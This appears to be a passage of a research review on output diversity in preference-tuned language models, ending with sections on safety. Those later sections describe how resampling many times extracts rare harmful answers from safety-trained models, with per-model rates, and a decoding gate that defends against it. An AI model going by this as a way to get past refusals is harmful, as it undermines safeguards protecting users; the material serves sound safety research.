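The capability argument predicts this pattern, and the experiment changed the variety while keeping the number of samples fixed. But changing the temperature alone, with no new training, gave more than half of the gain over DPO. The remaining 4% is at most eight problems, and probably far fewer, since the hard group was only part of a 200-problem sample. A problem counted as hard if a similar model had needed more than 64 samples to solve it, so the result applies to a narrow band of problems near the limit of a weak model's ability.

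Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, preference tuning with DPO made the model more overconfident. Higher values of α/β corrected this and eventually gave better calibration than the starting model, with similar accuracy. Slocum and colleagues note that adjusting the ordinary temperature works well when the answer is a single token, so this benefit may not require the new method.

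### Choosing different preference pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues keep DPO's objective and change the pairs it learns from. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization, works like this for each prompt:

1. Sample many answers and score each with a reward model.
2. Put the answers that score close to the highest reward in one group, and those that score close to the lowest in another.
3. Take the most unusual answer in the good group as the preferred one.
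4. Take the most common kind of answer in the bad group as the rejected one.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, its words are rare among the samples, or a language model judges it to be different. If one group contains only the best answer and the other only the worst, the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over 10,000 character descriptions, the proportion of unique names, cities and occupations was up to 30% higher than in the original model. It was up to 45.6% higher than in a model trained the same way with DPO, and quality scores were also better than with DPO. For stories, they report 74.6% more diversity with similar win rates.

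Random character descriptions are a favourable test, because almost any name is as good as another. The method had much less effect on tasks where some choices fail. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted it to agents that navigate a grid world, solve puzzles by changing the rules and shop on a simulated website. On average, the adapted method's success and variety scores differed from DPO's by no more than 0.02.

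Ko and colleagues' own method gives the model more information about alternatives. They return to a decision in the middle of a successful run and ask a much larger expert model for other actions. The expert then continues the run from each action to the end, which shows whether that action also leads to success.

Training makes failed actions less likely than successful ones and sets a target for dividing probability among the successful ones. Each successful action's target is proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference model. If the reference model splits probability 90/10 between two successful actions, the target is 75/25, which keeps some of the original preference but prevents one action from taking nearly all the probability.

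The agents were versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Variety here means the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Training method | Temperature | Success rate | Different successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.6 | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 0.6 | 76% | 0.40 |

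The new method outperforms DPO at every temperature tested. But the measure of variety counts only successes, so it rises when the agent succeeds more often. Dividing the last column by the success rate gives about 0.53 strategies per successful attempt for the new method, 0.55 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.46 for DPO. The new method therefore seems to have improved success while roughly preserving variety that DPO would have removed.

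In Ko and colleagues' experiments, raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 recovered nearly all the missing variety and lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, although they describe this as a tradeoff between variety and success. A high temperature may do less harm in these environments than in a long essay, because an agent chooses among a small number of valid actions.

They also tested whether the variety was useful. They took successful runs in the grid world, replaced one action with a different valid one and let the same agent continue. Their agent still reached the goal 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO. Variety can help within a single attempt when the usual route no longer works. The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, so it can't be used for many real tasks, such as those that involve sending an email.

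### Rewarding variety directly

Reinforcement learning can also include variety in the reward. DARLING, a method from 2025, rewards answers jointly for quality and diversity. If such a reward multiplies the two scores, an answer with zero quality gets nothing, however unusual it is, whereas adding them would still reward that answer for its diversity.

The reward also has to differ between answers in a group, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the rewards are equal. A single variety score shared by the whole group therefore won't work.

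Arabi and colleagues solve this problem for cases where the desired distribution is known. Each answer's reward is

2 × (target probability − share of the other answers in the group that match it).

Suppose the target is a fair coin and five samples are four heads and one tail. For each head, three of the other four samples are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.75) = −0.5. The tail has no match, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1. Training therefore makes tails more likely, and this effect weakens as the samples approach an even split.

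The table shows results for types of distribution that weren't in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training data. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Sampling error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each distribution | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
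| Reinforcement learning with the new reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Reinforcement learning works better than supervised training here because it reduces the error further and leaves the model's other abilities almost intact. When Arabi and colleagues trained the model on survey opinions and draws from an urn instead, the error fell by 80% to 92% on new examples of those tasks, but the MMLU score dropped by 2.1 points. The method works only with a limited set of outcomes whose probabilities are known, so it can't yet be used for essays or proofs.

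### Fine-tuning towards human variety

More variety isn't always an improvement. When told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, Arabi and colleagues' model gave heads a probability of 68%. Its flips would vary far more than the coin's, but heads would come up far too often.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compare a model's variety with that of the people it should imitate. They use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

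C = Σ pᵢ².

If people split 60/40 on a question, C is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that splits 90/10 has a C of 0.82, so the ratio of the model's C to the human C is 1.58. The model repeats itself too much if the ratio is above 1 and is too varied if it is below 1.

They fine-tuned four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. On one survey, the ratio for the model that started closest to that level first rose to 2.22.

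Before fine-tuning, two of the same four models wrote more varied programs than human programmers and two wrote less varied ones, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1. The comparison covers the structure of any program that is valid Python, so it doesn't show whether the programs solved more problems.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of KL(p, q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that has learned the human distribution well therefore can't be much more repetitive than people are.

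This helps explain why supervised fine-tuning reduced variety in the Olmo models, which learned from only two models' solutions, but increased it in some of the models in the survey experiment, which learned from many people's answers. The correction applies only to the kind of data used. The survey experiment doesn't show that the models became more varied at writing stories or solving maths problems.

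### How far the trade-off can be avoided

Several of these methods beat temperature on the same model, so the usual trade-off between diversity and quality isn't a fixed limit. The clearest improvements came from adding information that the model's probabilities lacked. Ko and colleagues used an expert model's alternative actions, and Skobelev and colleagues used thousands of human answers. Temperature and min-p only reshape existing probabilities, so they can't help much when the model gives a good answer almost no probability.

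Soft Preference Learning lowers quality at high settings and performs worse than DPO on easy problems. The quality of a merged model depends on the quality of the two models it combines.

Most of the experiments measured variety and average quality but didn't test whether the extra variety solved more problems. Slocum and colleagues tested this directly on maths problems and found a small gain over a well-chosen temperature. Ko and colleagues reported higher success rates, but their training also taught the agent which actions fail, so the results don't isolate the effect of variety. The models were also small. Most had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion.

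For someone who has a reliable checker and can run a hundred attempts, raising the temperature moderately is the easiest method to try, and it may capture much of the available gain. Retraining for variety is easier to justify when the problems are hard and the same model will make many attempts at them.

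## Whether varied outputs conflict with safety and reliability

Developers who restore variety to a model risk undoing part of what post-training was for. Whether they do depends on what "alignment" means, and researchers use the word for at least three goals:

- **Preferred answers:** the model gives the answers that people rate highly.
- **Safe and predictable behaviour:** the model refuses harmful requests, gets facts right and behaves the same way each time.
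- **Fair representation:** the model's answers reflect the range of people and views in society, not just the most common ones.

Preference tuning narrows a model's outputs. Methods that restore variety can lower average quality, but only slightly at moderate settings. Variety conflicts directly with safety on some prompts, because a model that refuses a harmful request only most of the time has failed. Narrow outputs often cause unfair representation, so more variety can also improve alignment.

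A model can also do well on one goal and badly on another. A model that always gives the majority's view on a policy question is predictable, and most raters may like it, but it leaves out the views of everyone who disagrees.

### How repeated sampling finds rare harmful answers

The pass@k formula applies to harmful answers as well as correct ones. If each answer a model gives to some request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% in 1,000 samples and 99.995% in 10,000.

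Someone who wants the harmful answer can usually recognise it, so one success among thousands of refusals is enough. The samples can also come from many different users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers each one harmfully with a probability of one in a million. It would produce one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, since some days would have several.)

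They also measured how often this happens by putting 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. For each request, they first took the most likely answer, then drew 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1.0. An automated judge classified each answer as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
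| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one for 63% of requests. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must be far lower, or Olmo's figure would be higher, but it could make more mistakes on other models' answers.

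Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a more efficient estimate. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If 20% of the copy's answers are harmful and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from small tests and report accurate forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

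As with correctness, safety depends only on the probability that a given sample is unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in 50 different wordings is still safe, as long as it always refuses. Variety is dangerous when the model refuses in some samples and complies in others.

How the risk is spread over requests matters too. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests 1% of the time on average. It might fail 1% of the time on every request, or every time on 1% of requests. If a million people each ask once, they would get about 10,000 harmful answers in either case. But someone who tries one randomly chosen request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer in the first case and only 1% in the second. More consistent refusals therefore protect against people who keep retrying a request, but they don't reduce the harm from single attempts unless they also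 lower the average.

### Consistent behaviour isn't always safe

A model can become less consistent without becoming more harmful. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model.

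When only the seed changed, the label varied on an average of 7.8% of prompts at a temperature of zero and 19.4% at 1.0. In theory, the seed shouldn't matter at zero, so the 7.8% must come from small computing differences and inconsistent labelling. Yet full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the less coherent answers at higher temperatures may have been less useful to someone with a harmful aim.

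Decisions varied most on requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all on requests about self-harm, so some of the inconsistency seems to come from unclear rules. A model with less varied outputs would treat such cases the same way every time, but that treatment could be wrong.

Consistency can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one date for an event 60% of the time and another date 40% of the time. A user who asks five times has a 91% chance of seeing both. If training sharpens the split to 98/2, the chance drops to 10%, although the favoured date is no more likely to be right. But most users ask only once, and they cannot see the uncertainty from a single date. A model that always gave both dates and indicated which was more likely would serve them better. This would require good calibration, which improved in Slocum and colleagues' experiments with Soft Preference Learning.

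Shared mistakes are a further risk when one model checks another. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases and a reviewing model misses a tenth of those mistakes, one case in 1,000 gets through. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the first model, it misses all of them, and one case in 100 gets through. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. The remedy is variety between models, because sampling one model at a higher temperature may not give it different blind spots.

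### The case that lost variety is a safety problem

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that AI safety research should treat the loss of diversity as a central concern. Rare cases can matter far more than their frequency suggests, as unusual traffic situations do for self-driving cars. Models that repeat dominant patterns also misrepresent minorities or leave them out. Over time, people who rely on such models may find it harder to imagine alternatives, and society may lose knowledge and the ability to innovate.

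The paper's criticism doesn't apply to all narrowing of outputs. In its terms, reducing toxic outputs to zero is "healthy mode collapse", while "emergent homogenization" is an unintended loss of variety that accompanies alignment training. Distinguishing the two requires deciding which differences matter. In the paper's method, an evaluator chooses features, scores every output on each one from 0 to 1, and averages the scores across outputs to find the model's default. The distance between an output's scores and this default measures how unusual the output is.

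In the paper's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote short love stories about a nurse. Some prompts also supplied the opening words. Three language models scored 201 stories per version.

| Opening supplied | Nurse is a man | Nurse is a woman | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
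| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The model almost never wrote about a male nurse unless the opening implied one. Even then, some of the "his partner" stories introduced a new male character and made the nurse a woman. Same-sex couples were much more common when the nurse was a man. The word "partner" alone can't explain this, because it had no such effect after "her".

The experiment is good evidence of a narrow and biased default on one prompt, but it doesn't include a base model, so it can't show whether alignment training caused the narrowness. An even split between men and women wouldn't necessarily be the right target, since most nurses are women. The larger claims about lost knowledge and imagination go well beyond what the experiment tested. Rios-Sialer also acknowledges that encouraging diversity can make a system less predictable and possibly misaligned.

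### Learning from raters who disagree

Standard preference tuning can leave out minority views because it turns a slight majority preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model's outputs. But learning from everyone's judgements might make a model less safe if some raters tolerate content that others find harmful. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of handling such disagreement.

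Researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

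| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer, so inclusion and safety don't have to conflict. Their comparison with full agreement is weak, because requiring full agreement discards about 85% of the responses and leaves little to train on. The comparison with averaging is more informative. Averaging reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating did, although it also merges the raters' views into one number. The advantage of keeping every rating over majority voting may therefore come from recording how strongly raters felt, not from preserving minority views. A separate comparison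 supports this explanation, since five-point ratings reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did (−0.242 versus −0.198).

It also mattered whose ratings the models learned from. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's.

The clearest trade-off was between training goals. Training on toxicity alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243, but training on toxicity and emotional awareness together lowered it by only 0.159. The combined training didn't significantly improve emotional awareness over training on toxicity alone.

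These experiments varied the feedback, and every model gave its most likely answer each time, so the results don't show whether more varied outputs are more or less toxic. They do suggest that a developer can account for disagreement among raters without giving up safety.

### Matching variety to the task

If variety helps on some tasks and hurts on others, a model could vary its answers only where that is useful. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide tasks into eight types, each with its own kind of useful variety:

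| Type of task | What should vary |
|---|---|
| One correct answer, such as the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers, such as any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice, such as rolling a die | The option chosen |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The strategy |
| Open-ended problem or design | The strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | The factual perspective |
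| Creative writing | Plot, genre, tone and so on |
| Advice or opinion | The viewpoint |

Their sampling method first has the model classify the prompt, then asks for several answers that differ in the way recommended in the table. They tested it on 344 prompts with five models, drawing five answers to each prompt. On questions with one correct answer, general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With their method, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave one answer. On maths problems, the method produced two or three different strategies, while general requests didn't produce varied ones.

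Jain and colleagues also argue that the usual trade-off between diversity and quality partly reflects poor measurement. For GPT-4o, the trade-off was large when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model. It nearly disappeared when language models judged both by standards suited to the task. This second measure somewhat favours their method, because the judges looked for the same kinds of variety that the prompts had requested. But in a small study, people who hadn't seen the task types mostly agreed with the judges about which answers differed.

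The method depends on classifying the prompt correctly. The commercial models did so about 85% of the time, and the two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, only about half the time. A model that misclassifies a factual question as a request for opinions could invent false alternatives to the correct answer.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts contexts by goal instead of by task. In factual contexts ("madness"), variation is an error. In interactional contexts ("magic"), such as brainstorming, variation is creativity. In societal contexts ("sin"), uniformity is the failure, because it erases or stereotypes groups. In safety contexts ("heaven"), developers want uniformity.

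One prompt can involve several of these goals. A person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs answers that give consistent medical facts, consistently avoid dangerous doses and offer varied treatment options. Dhingra also describes how training for one goal can harm another, citing work by Mire and colleagues (2025) in which reward models trained for safety penalised African American English. The framework is conceptual. Dhingra identifies conflicts but reports no experiments and does not propose how to resolve them.

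Three ordinary prompts show how far these two schemes get:

| Prompt | What should stay the same | What can usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | The answer, 408 | The method, if the user wants to see several |
| Write a story about a nurse | Any requirements the user sets | Plot, tone, setting and characters |
| Should the city introduce rent control? | The facts and the fairness of the summary | Which views appear, or their order and emphasis |

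The arithmetic question could belong to two of Jain and colleagues' types, since it has one correct answer but several methods of solution. The distinction matters for hard problems, though hardly for 17 × 24. Dhingra's framework classifies divergent reasoning as unreliable, whereas repeated sampling and voting depend on it. The attempts can vary and the user can still receive one dependable answer if a checker or a vote selects it from the samples.

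The story request is the easiest case. Varied stories are more useful to someone choosing among them, and their characters can be more representative. Safety rules still apply but exclude only a small part of what a story could contain.

The policy question is the hardest because neither scheme specifies where outputs should vary. A model could generate arguments for rent control half the time and against it the other half, which would represent both sides across all users but give each user a one-sided answer at random. Or it could always give the same balanced summary, which is predictable, fair to differing views, and better suited to a person who asks once. The capability argument gives little reason to prefer random one-sided answers here, since nobody is checking many answers to find one that works.

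### Keeping variety within permitted answers

In principle, a model could vary its answers freely on permitted requests and still refuse the others every time. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, built a sampling method that comes close. For each prompt, it works like this:

1. The model starts an answer by always choosing the most likely next token.
2. After each token, the software compares the text with a list of ways in which that model usually begins a refusal.
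3. If the text stops matching the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer at a high temperature.
4. If the text matches to the end, the user receives that refusal.

The test of the gated method covered seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and 2,650 prompts. A model should refuse about half of these prompts and answer the rest. At a temperature of 2.0, with cut-offs to keep the text coherent, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave when they always chose the most likely token. The gated method preserved 98.3%. It also used ordinary high-temperature sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the models didn't refuse, so it lost almost no variety there. Typical latency increased by only 2% to 4%.

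The remaining failures still add up over repeated attempts. With ordinary sampling, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. The gate reduced this to between 1.5% and 11.9%. When it detects a refusal, it returns the same refusal every time, so asking again doesn't change the answer. But it misses refusals that begin in an unusual way, and those prompts go back to random sampling.

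The gate also relies on the model's own judgement, so it can't stop a harmful answer that the model would give at a temperature of zero, and it preserves unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. Separate safety classifiers can catch some requests that the model would wrongly answer. Howard and colleagues tested three of these classifiers. Two preserved about as many refusals as the gate, and one preserved fewer. On prompts that the models were willing to answer, all three switched off high-temperature sampling more often than the gate did.

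The evidence for training methods is much weaker. The results for Soft Preference Learning, Diverse Preference Optimization and Direct Diversity Optimization cover quality, accuracy and task success, not whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Arabi and colleagues found that their training preserved a model's ability to follow instructions, but this doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful ones. Sumita and colleagues warn that merging a model with its base version may weaken its safety behaviour.

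Training could in theory apply different rules to different prompts. DARLING is a training method that rewards both quality and diversity, and in preliminary experiments Jain and colleagues gave it a measure of diversity that depends on the task. This increased useful variety and could also reduce variety where answers should agree, but none of their eight task types covers harmful requests. Rios-Sialer proposes a training objective that rewards diversity but penalises specified features, such as toxicity. The experiment with nurse stories doesn't test this penalty.

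A proper test would measure refusals before and after diversity training, at the same temperature and with many answers per request, because a single answer per request can miss rare failures. If training raised the chance of a harmful answer to one in 1,000 on every request, a test with one answer to each of 313 requests would find no harmful answers 73% of the time.
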